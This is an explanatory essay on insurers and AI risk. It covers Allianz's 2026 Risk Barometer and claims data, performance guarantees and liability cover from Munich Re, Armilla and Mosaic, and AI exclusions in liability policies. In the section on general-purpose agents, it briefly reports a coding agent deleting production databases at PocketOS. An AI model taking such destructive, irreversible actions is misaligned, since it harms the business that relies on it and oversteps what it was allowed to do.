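# How Allianz and other insurers treat AI risk, and what that shows about severe harm

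## What Allianz's survey and claims data measure

Allianz, a German company, is one of the world's largest insurers, and its Allianz Commercial arm insures businesses against risks such as fires, cyber-attacks and lawsuits. Each year Allianz Commercial surveys people who work with business risk. Its *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), published in January, ranked artificial intelligence second among business risks, behind cyber incidents. Ten months later, Allianz Commercial reported in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz (*Allianz*, 2026) that, on current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

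The two findings don't contradict each other, because the survey records what worried respondents in late 2025, while claims data record losses that policyholders have reported to insurers, sorted by cause. Someone assessing how dangerous AI is could cite the survey as grounds for alarm and the claims data as grounds for calm, and both uses need checking.

A company that buys insurance pays a premium, the price of the policy. In return, the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a limit, the most it will pay under that policy. Suppose a manufacturer pays $100,000 a year for liability cover with a limit of $10 million. If a faulty product leads to $4 million in court awards, the insurer pays them, less any share that the policy leaves with the manufacturer. If the awards come to $30 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the manufacturer pays the rest. To set the premium, the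 insurer estimates how often such losses happen and how large they are, mostly from past claims, then adds its costs and a margin.

Insurers organize their policies and claims records by line of business, meaning a class of insurance such as cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' (D&O) liability. D&O insurance pays when shareholders or others sue executives over how they ran a company. Insurers normally record a claim under the line that pays it. They also buy insurance from reinsurers such as Munich Re, which bear part of the losses in exchange for part of the premiums. Some insurers now sell policies for AI failures, including Munich Re's aiSure and liability cover backed by the Lloyd's market, while others have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

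Severe AI risk, by contrast, is the possibility of AI causing mass casualties, economic loss beyond what private insurers can pay, or a lasting loss of human control. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice falls far short of that, as does a $100 million lawsuit, which is about the size of the largest AI cases in Allianz's November announcement.

### How the Risk Barometer works

In October and November 2025, Allianz surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories for the 2026 edition. They included its customers, insurance brokers and trade organizations, as well as its own risk consultants, claims experts, senior managers and underwriters (the staff who decide which risks to insure and on what terms). About 44% answered for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, 24% for mid-sized companies and 31% for companies with less than $100 million.

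Each respondent chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks they considered most important. Cyber incidents were named by 42% of respondents, AI by 32%, business interruption by 29%, changes in legislation and regulation by 26%, and natural catastrophes by 21%. The published figures add up to about 274%, so respondents named about 2.7 risks on average. Because each person could name only three, a risk that gains many mentions will usually take them from other risks.

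AI ranked first in seven countries, including Australia, Brazil and Mexico, but fourth in the United States and eighth in France. Among respondents from the smallest companies, 36% named it, slightly above the overall share.

Allianz also asked how people saw AI's effect on their industry. Some 44% saw more benefits than risks, 19% saw more risks than benefits, 12% called the effect neither positive nor negative, and 25% did not know yet. Allianz presents these as the views of its "respondents", but it almost certainly put each follow-up question only to those who had picked the risk in question. The AI question was answered by 1,084 people, or 32% of the sample, which is also the share who had named AI as a top risk. The shares match in the same way for the follow-up questions on cyber (1,395 people, 42%), business interruption (970, 29%), climate change (639, 19%) and political violence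 (496, 15%).

If so, many people who saw AI as a top risk were not pessimistic about it. Among respondents who put AI in their top three, those who thought it did their industry more good than harm outnumbered the pessimists by more than two to one. The pessimists were roughly 200 people, or 6% of the whole sample.

### The renamed category

Allianz Commercial lists AI's ranks as a single series: 11th in 2021, 12th in 2022, 14th in 2023, 12th in 2024, 10th in 2025 and 2nd in 2026. AI's share of responses rose from 10% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, the biggest rise of any risk.

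But Allianz renamed the category for 2026. In 2025 it was "New technologies", with the risk impact of artificial intelligence as its example. In 2026 it was "Artificial intelligence", with implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation or disinformation as examples. The older name goes back at least to Allianz's *Appendix Risk Barometer 2023* (2023). Allianz notes the change on the 2026 methodology page but still presents the rankings as one continuous series.

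The new label may explain part of the jump. People skimming a list of some twenty risks may be more likely to notice "Artificial intelligence", which had been in the news every day, than "New technologies". The new examples also cover concerns, such as disinformation, that a respondent in 2024 might have placed under reputation or politics, or left out. If respondents read the labels literally, though, the renaming should have reduced votes, because the new category is narrower and someone worried about robotics or quantum computing no longer has an obvious option to choose.

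The same survey suggests that the list of options can affect the results. For 2026, "Biodiversity and nature risks" appeared as a new option with 4%, and "Pollution event" fell from 6% to 1%. Companies are unlikely to have stopped worrying about pollution in one year, so some probably chose the new option instead. However, when Allianz renamed "Shortage of skilled workforce" as "Talent or labor issues", the option's share fell only from 9% to 8%. Neither change is a close parallel to the AI case.

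The new label could have changed the ranking without having a huge effect. Suppose real concern about AI had doubled in the year, from 10% to 20%. With the other shares unchanged, AI would have come about fifth, and another ten points from a more eye-catching name would have put it second. The name probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the old category already mentioned AI and companies' use of AI was growing fast in 2025. But the published data can't separate the effect of the name from that of growing concern. The pool of respondents also changed. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2025* (2025) drew on 3,778 people in 106 countries. Giving half of a sample the old wording and the other half the new wording would isolate the effect of the name, but Allianz has published no such test.

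### What Allianz counts as an AI loss

The survey report sorts companies' worries about AI into three kinds. Operational risks are business interruption, "failed or misaligned systems" and errors that spread through automated workflows. Legal and compliance risks include breaches of new regulations and liability for harm that an AI system causes. Reputational risks cover damage to a brand from misinformation, unethical use of AI, data breaches or biased decisions. In each case the loss falls on a particular company. The report treats misaligned systems as an operational problem for a business, whereas in AI safety "misaligned" describes systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Allianz Commercial said in its January press release that respondents expected AI risks to grow, especially those involving liability.

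After surveying concerns about AI, Allianz Commercial published a report on AI losses in November 2026, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*. It divides the losses into four categories by the role AI played. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives cases for all four.

In a direct AI loss, the system's own error is the main cause of harm. The example is a truck crash whose victim claimed that a driver-assistance system had failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot. That is an allegation, and such a case depends on establishing what the system detected.

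An AI-related loss is one where AI is an important factor but the harm comes through a company's governance, its legal position or a third party. Allianz's main example is "AI washing", in which executives overstate what their company's AI can do and shareholders sue when the truth comes out. These cases can arise even if the AI has not malfunctioned or hardly exists.

An AI-accelerated loss occurs when someone uses AI to commit or scale up an attack or fraud. For example, the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after fraudsters used a deepfake video call to deceive an employee in Hong Kong.

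In an AI-dependency loss, something other than AI fails first, and reliance on AI makes the disruption longer or more expensive. In one claim Allianz handled, a cyber-related outage took down the supply chain platform on which a large retailer used AI to run its forecasting, inventory and warehouse operations. The retailer's distribution centers switched to paper, staff picked the wrong products, and deliveries ran late. Michael Daum, who heads Allianz Commercial's center for AI risk and claims, thinks the dependency on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

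This broad definition of an AI loss includes frauds that would have been frauds without AI and outages that AI did not cause. An insurer has good reason to define it this broadly, because it wants to know about everything that could increase its payments. But a total of all four categories would be a poor measure of how often AI systems themselves do damage.

The report also gives figures for the trend. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, a rise of about 150% in two years. In the United States, shareholders filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. According to Hinton, the figures up to 2025 come from Cornerstone Research and the 2026 figure from *The D&O Diary*, so part of the increase could reflect a difference in what each source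 counts. By the middle of 2026, artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers. The FBI put Americans' losses to AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025, compared with $16.6 billion for all cybercrime losses in 2024.

Incident counts depend on what gets reported, and journalists were presumably looking harder for AI stories in 2025 than in 2023. A lawsuit is stronger evidence than a reported incident, though the plaintiff may still lose.

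Allianz says it is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros. In the press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, it says that cases such as the vehicle accidents and the securities suits could easily cost the insurance industry a total of around $100 million. Hinton reads this as $100 million for each case. Either way, these claims are large by ordinary standards but far smaller than the losses from a natural disaster such as the California wildfires of January 2025, which cost insurers around $40 billion.

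### Why the claims are few

Allianz's main explanation for the gap between its survey and its claims data is that AI losses are already in the data but recorded under other categories. A deepfake fraud is recorded as crime, a misleading statement about AI as directors and officers (D&O) liability, and a defective driving system as product liability. Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's part in a claim. Often the policyholder doesn't know about it either, because employees use public AI tools without approval and leave no record. Some cases fit two categories, such as a facial recognition tool that violates people's privacy. Allianz's July 2026 article *AI Risk* had already described a "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role that nobody can prove. By November, Daum was calling the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg".

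Some AI losses must be recorded under older headings, since a case like the Arup fraud fits easily into one. Nobody outside the industry can judge how many. There would be few confirmed claims if AI losses were rare, but also if they were common and mislabeled. To find out which is true, an insurer could sample closed claims from several lines and check the files for signs of AI. Allianz is building a system to record AI as a cause across all its lines, which should help with future claims.

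The iceberg image tends to obscure the fact that mislabeled losses have already been recorded. If AI caused a tenth of cyber claims, insurers have already paid those claims and counted them in the cyber totals. Relabeling them would move AI up the list of causes but would not change the total paid so far. It would matter for forecasting, because a growing cause deserves more attention than a static one.

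Allianz's second explanation is that losses tend to lag behind adoption. In early 2026, most companies were still trying AI out, and only a small group had begun to use it across the whole enterprise. Liability claims are slow to appear because someone has to suffer harm, trace it, sue, and win or settle. The rise in securities suits fits this explanation. The timing does too, since a technology that spread through offices in 2024 and 2025 would not yet have produced many finished court cases. Unlike the first explanation, this one can be tested. If it is right, confirmed AI losses should climb steeply over the next few years even if insurers keep recording claims as they do now.

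Businesses may also worry about AI more than the harm warrants, though Allianz does not press this explanation. The survey's results for natural catastrophes offer some support for it. Their share fell from 29% to 21% after a year in which only three North Atlantic storms made landfall and no hurricane struck the United States. Yet insured catastrophe losses in 2025 came to about $107 billion, exceeding $100 billion for the sixth year running. Mabé Villar-Vega, a catastrophe researcher at Allianz Commercial, suggested that awareness may fade when disasters are out of the headlines. Heavy news coverage can presumably have the opposite effect and raise a risk's ranking before losses occur.

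All three explanations are probably true to some degree. The lag seems the best supported, because it follows from how adoption and litigation work and doesn't assume unrecorded losses. The claim about hidden losses deserves more caution, partly because it comes from Allianz, which sells insurance and advice on risk. Allianz Commercial's *Reports* page presents the November study as showing how businesses can "better understand, manage and transfer AI-related risks", and transferring a risk mostly means buying insurance against it. A client is more likely to buy if it believes its real exposure is much larger than its records suggest. The lag explanation helps sales too. Allianz therefore has a commercial interest in its estimate of what the data fail to capture. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and Allianz did volunteer the unflattering fact that AI misses the top 20.

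### What a rank of second can support

AI's second-place ranking in the Risk Barometer does not show that experts consider it the second-greatest danger, because nearly every step of that inference fails.

The survey's respondents are experts in business risk, and Allianz asked them about an industry they understood. Many will have good information on how AI is going wrong in banking or logistics. Allianz did not require them to know about the capabilities of advanced AI systems or how people might lose control of those systems.

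AI's rank as the "second-greatest" risk is based on how many respondents named it, not on how severe they thought it was. A respondent who considered AI a distant third behind cyber-attacks and tariffs added as much to its score as one who was extremely worried about it. Suppose that, of a hundred respondents, forty name a risk they consider a moderate nuisance and ten name another that they think could destroy their company. The moderate nuisance would rank higher. About two thirds of the actual respondents did not name AI at all.

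Calling the survey a ranking of dangers would also be misleading. A danger is normally judged by how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and Allianz asked respondents for neither. It asked which risks were most important for the year ahead, so a rare disaster can rank low even if it would be severe. "Human health risk", with a pandemic outbreak as its example, came 19th in 2026 with 3%, just below product recalls. Allianz's own researchers put the worldwide loss of output from Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023 at about $12 trillion. Few respondents can have forgotten the pandemic, but they didn't expect another one in 2026 or didn't think it should be among their company's top three concerns.

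Allianz also asked the same 3,338 people about "black swans", its term for rarer and larger events that are unforeseen, highly disruptive and economically damaging. According to Allianz Commercial's *Business Black Swans* (2026), respondents could choose up to three scenarios from a list as the most plausible for their company in the next five years. The trade magazine Risk & Insurance reported the share of respondents who chose each of eight scenarios in *Supply Chain Paralysis and Internet Outages Emerge as Top Business Black Swans* (2026).

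| Scenario | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Global supply chain paralysis from a geopolitical conflict | 51% |
| Global internet outage | 47% |
| Collapse of a major financial institution, or a sovereign debt crisis | 30% |
| Mass social unrest and political instability | 29% |
| Climate disaster and energy grid failure at the same time | 29% |
| Quantum computing breakthrough | 19% |
| Global health crisis | 17% |
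| Resource scarcity | 9% |

None of the eight scenarios concerns AI. The closest is the internet outage. Allianz Commercial's *Geopolitical instability and interconnected risks raise fears of Black Swan scenarios* (2026) links that scenario's high score to growing awareness of "cyber and artificial intelligence (AI) risks". This is Allianz's interpretation. The scenario mentions a major cyber-attack or a communications failure as the cause, so a respondent could choose it without thinking of AI.

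The eight shares add up to 231%, compared with 274% for the main ranking, so respondents may also have chosen options outside these eight, or they may have made fewer choices. Either way, there is no published figure for how many of them find an AI catastrophe plausible. The 32% who named AI in the yearly ranking can't be used as an estimate, because the answers depend so much on the question. Health went from 3% in the one-year ranking to 17% in the five-year list. A breakthrough in quantum computing has no category of its own in the yearly ranking, but almost a fifth of the same respondents chose it when Allianz offered it as a possible black swan.

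## What AI insurance policies pay for

Unlike someone answering a survey, an insurer that sells a policy has to pay if it has misjudged the risk. Several insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, meaning policies that expressly include AI-caused losses. This removes the doubt left by "silent" policies, which neither expressly include nor exclude them.

Affirmative cover takes two main forms. A performance guarantee pays when an AI model falls short of an agreed level of accuracy or reliability. A third-party liability policy pays when someone outside the insured company, usually a customer, claims that the company's AI harmed them. It normally covers legal fees as well as damages.

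### How a performance guarantee works

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud, and now sells this kind of cover under the name aiSure. One version is for software vendors that promise customers their model will reach a certain accuracy. If the model falls short, Munich Re reimburses the vendor for what it owes those customers. Another version covers the losses of companies that use AI themselves, such as a carmaker that relies on it for final inspections. Munich Re also sells liability cover for discrimination and copyright claims under the same name.

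According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer first examines how the developer built and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by the Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, lists the checks on those results: how they vary over time and between subsets of the data, and how the model does in stress tests. A better and more stable model gets a lower premium.

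The two sides then agree on a measure and a threshold. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation model might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system to detect 95% of defects, and a fraud detector to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer writes the threshold into the policy and monitors the model by comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model misses the threshold, the insurer pays. Nobody has to prove negligence, which would often be difficult because even a carefully built model makes some mistakes.

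Munich Re's *aiSure* names clients including FUGU, which screens online sales for fraud, and Barkr, which values luxury assets that borrowers offer as collateral. Munich Re covers Barkr's promise to pay lenders the difference if a valuation is wrong. Another client, TWAICE, estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries without removing them for testing. Carrier Management quotes a Munich Re scientist as saying that customers receive eight times what they paid if an estimate is off by more than 2%. The magazine takes "what they paid" to mean the price of the battery, though the price of the estimate seems more plausible.

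In all of these cases, the model's output can eventually be checked. A shop learns which orders were fraudulent, a lender learns what the watch sells for, and a laboratory can test the battery. Without such results, the insurer would have nothing to compare the output with.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A vendor sells a fraud filter to an online shop and guarantees that it will catch at least 98% of fraudulent orders over a year. The shop receives 10,000 fraudulent orders a year, worth $500 each. In the past the filter has missed 1.5% of them, so in a normal year it misses 150 orders and the shop loses $75,000. The policy doesn't cover that loss, because everyone expects it. It pays only for misses beyond the 2% that the guarantee allows. Each percentage point above 2% means 100 more missed orders and costs the insurer $50,000, up to a limit of $500,000.

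Bad luck alone will almost never trigger a payment. If the filter's errors are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly miss rate is √(0.015 × 0.985 / 10,000), or about 0.12 percentage points, which puts the threshold about four standard deviations above the average. The insurer mainly covers the risk that conditions change. Prosiegel describes two such changes. In covariate shift, the incoming data stop resembling the training data, as when the shop starts selling in a new country. In concept drift, the same data come to mean something different, as when fraudsters learn to imitate good customers.

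Suppose the insurer has studied how similar filters performed over time and arrives at these estimates:

| Miss rate for the year | Chance | Payout | Chance × payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| 4% | 8% | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| 10% | 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The expected payout is $16,000. If the insurer adds 50% for costs and profit, the premium is $24,000. But if the true chance of the worst case is 4% rather than 2%, the expected payout rises to $24,000, which equals the whole premium. The price therefore depends heavily on the chance of a rare bad year, and past data contain the least information about such years.

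Munich Re says its AI insurance suits "high frequency, low severity events", which can add up to a large loss. It contrasts this insurance with traditional policies against catastrophes. The fraud filter fits the description because no single fraudulent order it misses matters much, and the insurer has thousands to count.

In February 2026, Mosaic began selling a version of the product to AI vendors worldwide. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) gives the initial limit as 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic's cyber underwriters assess the risks and sell the policies, while Munich Re supplies technical expertise and data. Claims should be quick to settle, because the insurer compares a measured figure with an agreed one and doesn't have to investigate fault. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment remain covered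 by cyber policies and by technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which protect technology companies against claims over faulty work. Mosaic wants historical data on the model's predictions before it offers cover, so a model with no track record would presumably be hard to insure.

### Lloyd's and the Armilla policy

Armilla, a Toronto company, sells third-party liability cover for AI through Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace run by a corporation that is not itself an insurer. Members of the market form syndicates, which price risks and often share large ones with each other. A managing agent runs each syndicate and employs its underwriters.

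A managing agent can also authorize an outside company, which Lloyd's calls a coverholder, to sell policies on a syndicate's behalf. Lloyd's had more than 4,000 coverholders in 2021. According to the Lloyd's *Coverholder Guide* (2021), the contract between the managing agent and the coverholder sets out the types of risk the coverholder may accept, the limits it may offer and the total premium it may take on. Armilla is a coverholder, so it issues the policies while the syndicates bear the losses. "Lloyd's-backed" therefore means that particular syndicates have agreed to take certain risks up to certain amounts, not that the whole market has endorsed the product.

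Armilla launched its liability policy on April 30, 2025, backed by Chaucer and other Lloyd's underwriters (Armilla, 2025). Insurance Journal reported that the policy was for companies in the United States but covered claims worldwide. The policy pays for harm from hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift (performance that worsens over time) and other departures from expected behavior, along with the cost of defending a lawsuit.

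However, a single hallucination was not enough for a payout under the launch policy. The policy resembled a performance guarantee, since a claim required a measurable decline in the chatbot's performance. Armilla said it could pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report that Armilla reprinted. In the same report, Armilla considered the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal ordered to honor a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The policy would presumably not have covered a chatbot that had always invented discounts at the same rate.

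Armilla assesses each model before insuring it and estimates how likely its performance is to degrade. Tom Graham of Chaucer said his company would turn down systems it judged too prone to breakdown. Armilla says assessing models this way lets it price AI risk accurately without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). That seems only partly right, because testing can show how often a model makes mistakes, but not how often those mistakes lead to lawsuits or how much courts will award.

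Armilla (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organization in January and added cover for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The agent failures it lists are wrong decisions, improper use of software tools, and errors in judging when to refer a problem to a person. According to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, the limit for any one model is $5 million. By comparison, a broker at Lockton told the Financial Times that a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might allow only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

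In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla combined their policies in a product called Vanguard AI. It provides at least $25 million for AI liability and a separate $10 million for cyber losses, so a large AI claim doesn't use up the money available after a cyber-attack. Chaucer's policy covers data breaches, ransomware, outages and liability for technology services. Armilla's covers losses from a model's behavior when no cyber event has occurred.

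Rules agreed in advance divide the loss from a mixed incident according to the harm. If an attacker broke into a bank's chatbot, stole customer records and made the chatbot give bad advice, the theft would probably fall under the cyber cover, while customers who followed the advice might have claims under the AI cover. Chaucer's announcement doesn't include the rules, so it is hard to say how they would apply to a loss with two causes and one harm. The retailer in Allianz's AI-dependency case had such a loss when a cyber-related outage disabled its AI-run supply chain.

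### Prices, sales and demand

One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) gives prices for a performance warranty from Armilla, which is separate from the liability policy. The premium is 3% to 5% of what the customer pays for the model, and the limit equals the model's annual cost. A customer paying $200,000 a year for a model would get at most $200,000 of cover, for a premium of $6,000 to $10,000. The initial assessment costs another $10,000 to $20,000, although customers of the same model can share one. The low limit makes the warranty resemble a money-back guarantee, and a customer who lost millions by relying on the model would recover only a small part.

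Munich Re, Mosaic, Armilla and Chaucer don't appear to have published how many policies they have sold, what premiums they have collected or what claims they have paid for any of these products. Bertram says Munich Re has claims experience with its cover but gives no figures. Armilla cites more than 500 AI evaluations, which are not the same as policies sold. The aiSure web page features ten client companies and two insurance partners. One of the clients, the loan software company MKIII, is also a showcase customer on Armilla's site. The chief executive of Testudo, a start-up with a similar product, told S&P Global that generative AI cover was a "fairly unique niche".

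Without claims figures, outsiders can't check whether the insurers have priced the risk correctly. Munich Re has sold this cover for eight years, so it has probably not suffered losses bad enough to make it stop. But a company of its size could keep a small product going for years without making much money from it.

The published evidence on demand is better. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey by the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. In February 2025, the association surveyed 600 business insurance customers online, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents had to have a basic understanding of generative AI, use it at work, have bought or renewed business insurance in the past three years, and have a say in those decisions.

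More than 90% of respondents said they would value insurance against generative AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Cybersecurity was the risk they most often wanted to insure, followed by liability to customers and suppliers. Over 40% saw a place for standalone AI policies. More than 70% of businesses with over 50 employees would pay at least 10% extra, compared with less than 40% of the smallest businesses.

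These numbers probably overstate what companies would buy. The question asked about a percentage of the organization's current insurance costs, so a company that spends $1 million a year on all its insurance would be offering another $100,000 for AI cover alone. Respondents did not see a real policy with a price and a limit. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large businesses also believed that their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Businesses that do have this cover have less reason to buy a new policy, and many of those that are mistaken will find out only when they claim.

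The survey also found more demand among companies that had suffered severe AI failures. This is a problem for insurers, because a premium based on the average company will be too low if the riskiest companies are the most likely to buy.

### The hard case of a general-purpose agent

These policies show that insurers can measure and price some AI failures when the task is narrow and the coverage limit is low. A general-purpose agent is much harder to insure, because nobody can specify in advance what tasks it will do or what harm it might cause. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production databases at the software company PocketOS (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*).

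An accuracy threshold would be a poor way to insure against that. An agent that completes 99.9% of 100,000 tasks fails 100 times, and its score is the same whether all the failures are trivial or one of them destroys a database. An insurer could instead set a threshold for destructive actions alone, but to show with 95% confidence that an agent takes them in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks without one. Those tasks would have to resemble the agent's future work, and a major update to the model could make the results obsolete. The sample Armilla warranty avoids both problems by excluding losses that arise when the customer's data differ from the test data or when the vendor's changes alter the model's performance.

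Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine says in Jia and colleagues' report that a general-purpose language model, even in a specialized job, can respond to such a wide range of requests that an insurer can hardly foresee every possible incident.

Insurers are nevertheless starting to cover agents. In November, Rosanes (2026) reported on a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*. Armilla gives the example of a purchasing agent that places orders with the wrong suppliers. The policy ties the agent to a measure of order accuracy, so it insures the agent as an ordering system with a narrow task. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This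 could make agents easier to insure if the monitoring catches the expensive mistakes.

Insurers can cover a broad range of tasks, as they do for doctors, lawyers and executives, whose work nobody can fully specify either. But for those professions, insurers have decades of claims from many people whose mistakes are mostly unrelated. AI agents have no such record yet, and thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake in the same week.

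Until that record exists, an insurer can protect itself by setting a low coverage limit. If it caps cover for an AI agent at $5 million, it has to estimate how likely the agent is to cause a loss of up to that amount, but it has little reason to estimate how much larger the loss could be.

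## What insurers exclude, and why

While Armilla and Munich Re were designing policies to cover AI failures, other insurers were looking for ways to exclude them from the policies they already sold. Most of those policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover an AI loss becomes clear only when someone files a claim.

When a policy doesn't mention AI, the customer often benefits. A general liability policy covers injury and damage that a business causes to others, apart from a list of exclusions. If AI isn't on the list, the insurer will probably have to pay, even though it never charged for the risk. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.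 But customers may also be relying on cover that the insurer will dispute. In a survey by another reinsurance broker, Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

### The precedent of silent cyber

About twenty years ago, insurers realized that their ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced, as Lyons recounts in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). They responded by adding cyber exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. In July 2019, Lloyd's required every policy in its market to either exclude cyber losses or cover them explicitly. It applied the rule first to property damage, then to liability and reinsurance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026).

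Insurers therefore excluded cyber losses from some policies and sold coverage for them in others. Munich Re put the worldwide cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion for 2025.

AI losses may be harder to separate out than cyber losses, which usually start with an identifiable event, such as a ransomware attack. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* points out that AI output becomes part of a company's own conduct, including its advice and hiring. If a consultant gives bad advice after reading a chatbot's summary, it is hard to say whether the resulting claim is for an AI loss or an ordinary professional mistake.

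### What insurers did in 2025

W.R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, wrote an AI exclusion it called "absolute" for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which protect people who manage employee benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The policyholder need not have used AI itself, and an allegation may be enough. The exclusion also applies to a company's statements about AI, as Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh note in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*. It would therefore exclude a shareholder suit over "AI washing", the main example in Allianz's AI-related category.

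On November 23, 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding liability for AI tools such as chatbots and agents, as summarized in PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. In an Illinois filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said claims from it would "likely increase over time". But AIG told the newspaper that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions for now. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* says AIG told regulators this instead. Neither summary quotes Great American's wording, so it is unclear how broad its exclusion would be.

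Headlines about these filings tended to treat three steps as one. Someone drafts an exclusion form and offers it to insurers, an insurer asks a state regulator for permission to use it, and the insurer attaches it to a customer's policy. The customer loses cover only at the last step. By November 2025, AIG had asked for permission but said it didn't intend to attach the form to policies.

### The three ISO forms

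The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many US insurers build their policies on. In 2025 it wrote optional exclusions for generative AI, effective from January 2026. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, insurers had asked for them. The three main forms differ in what they remove:

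| Form | Cover it modifies | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes claims for defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. Completed operations means work that a contractor has finished and left.

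CG 40 48, printed in full in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. A chatbot clearly meets this definition. Lyons illustrates insurers' worries with a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, but that system may not meet the definition. It only accepts or rejects parts, so its status would depend on whether a court considered "reject" a response. The same doubt applies to the driver-assistance system in Allianz's truck case.

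The form excludes coverage for injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that insurers can read very broadly. It doesn't limit the exclusion by who used the AI or how much the AI contributed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

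Courts may not accept the broadest reading. They generally interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, according to the law blog Policyholder Pulse, and have ordered insurers to pay when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. As of July 2026, no leading case had tested an AI exclusion, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

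### One claim, with and without the form

Suppose a small company makes electric heaters and has $1 million of general liability cover. An employee asks a chatbot to shorten the instruction leaflet. The new version leaves out the warning to keep the heater a meter from curtains, and the employee doesn't notice. A customer's house burns down, and the customer sues for $600,000.

Under a silent policy, this is an ordinary product claim, whether a person or an AI wrote the leaflet. The insurer hires lawyers and pays the $600,000 if the customer wins.

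If CG 40 47 is attached, the insurer can refuse coverage because the property damage arguably arose out of generative AI. The company then pays its own lawyers as well as any damages. It might argue that the employee's failure to check the leaflet caused the fire, or that the customer never read the leaflet, but it would have to dispute the refusal while defending the customer's suit. If CG 40 48 is attached instead, the insurer still pays, because that form leaves property damage covered.

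Nothing about this loss is catastrophic. CG 40 47 would remove it even if the fire had only scorched a curtain.

### How far the exclusions have spread

In April 2026, The Information reported that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had sought approval for AI exclusions in general liability policies, and that state regulators had granted more than 80% of such requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators mainly oversee insurers' solvency and the treatment of consumers, so their approval doesn't mean they consider AI too dangerous to insure.

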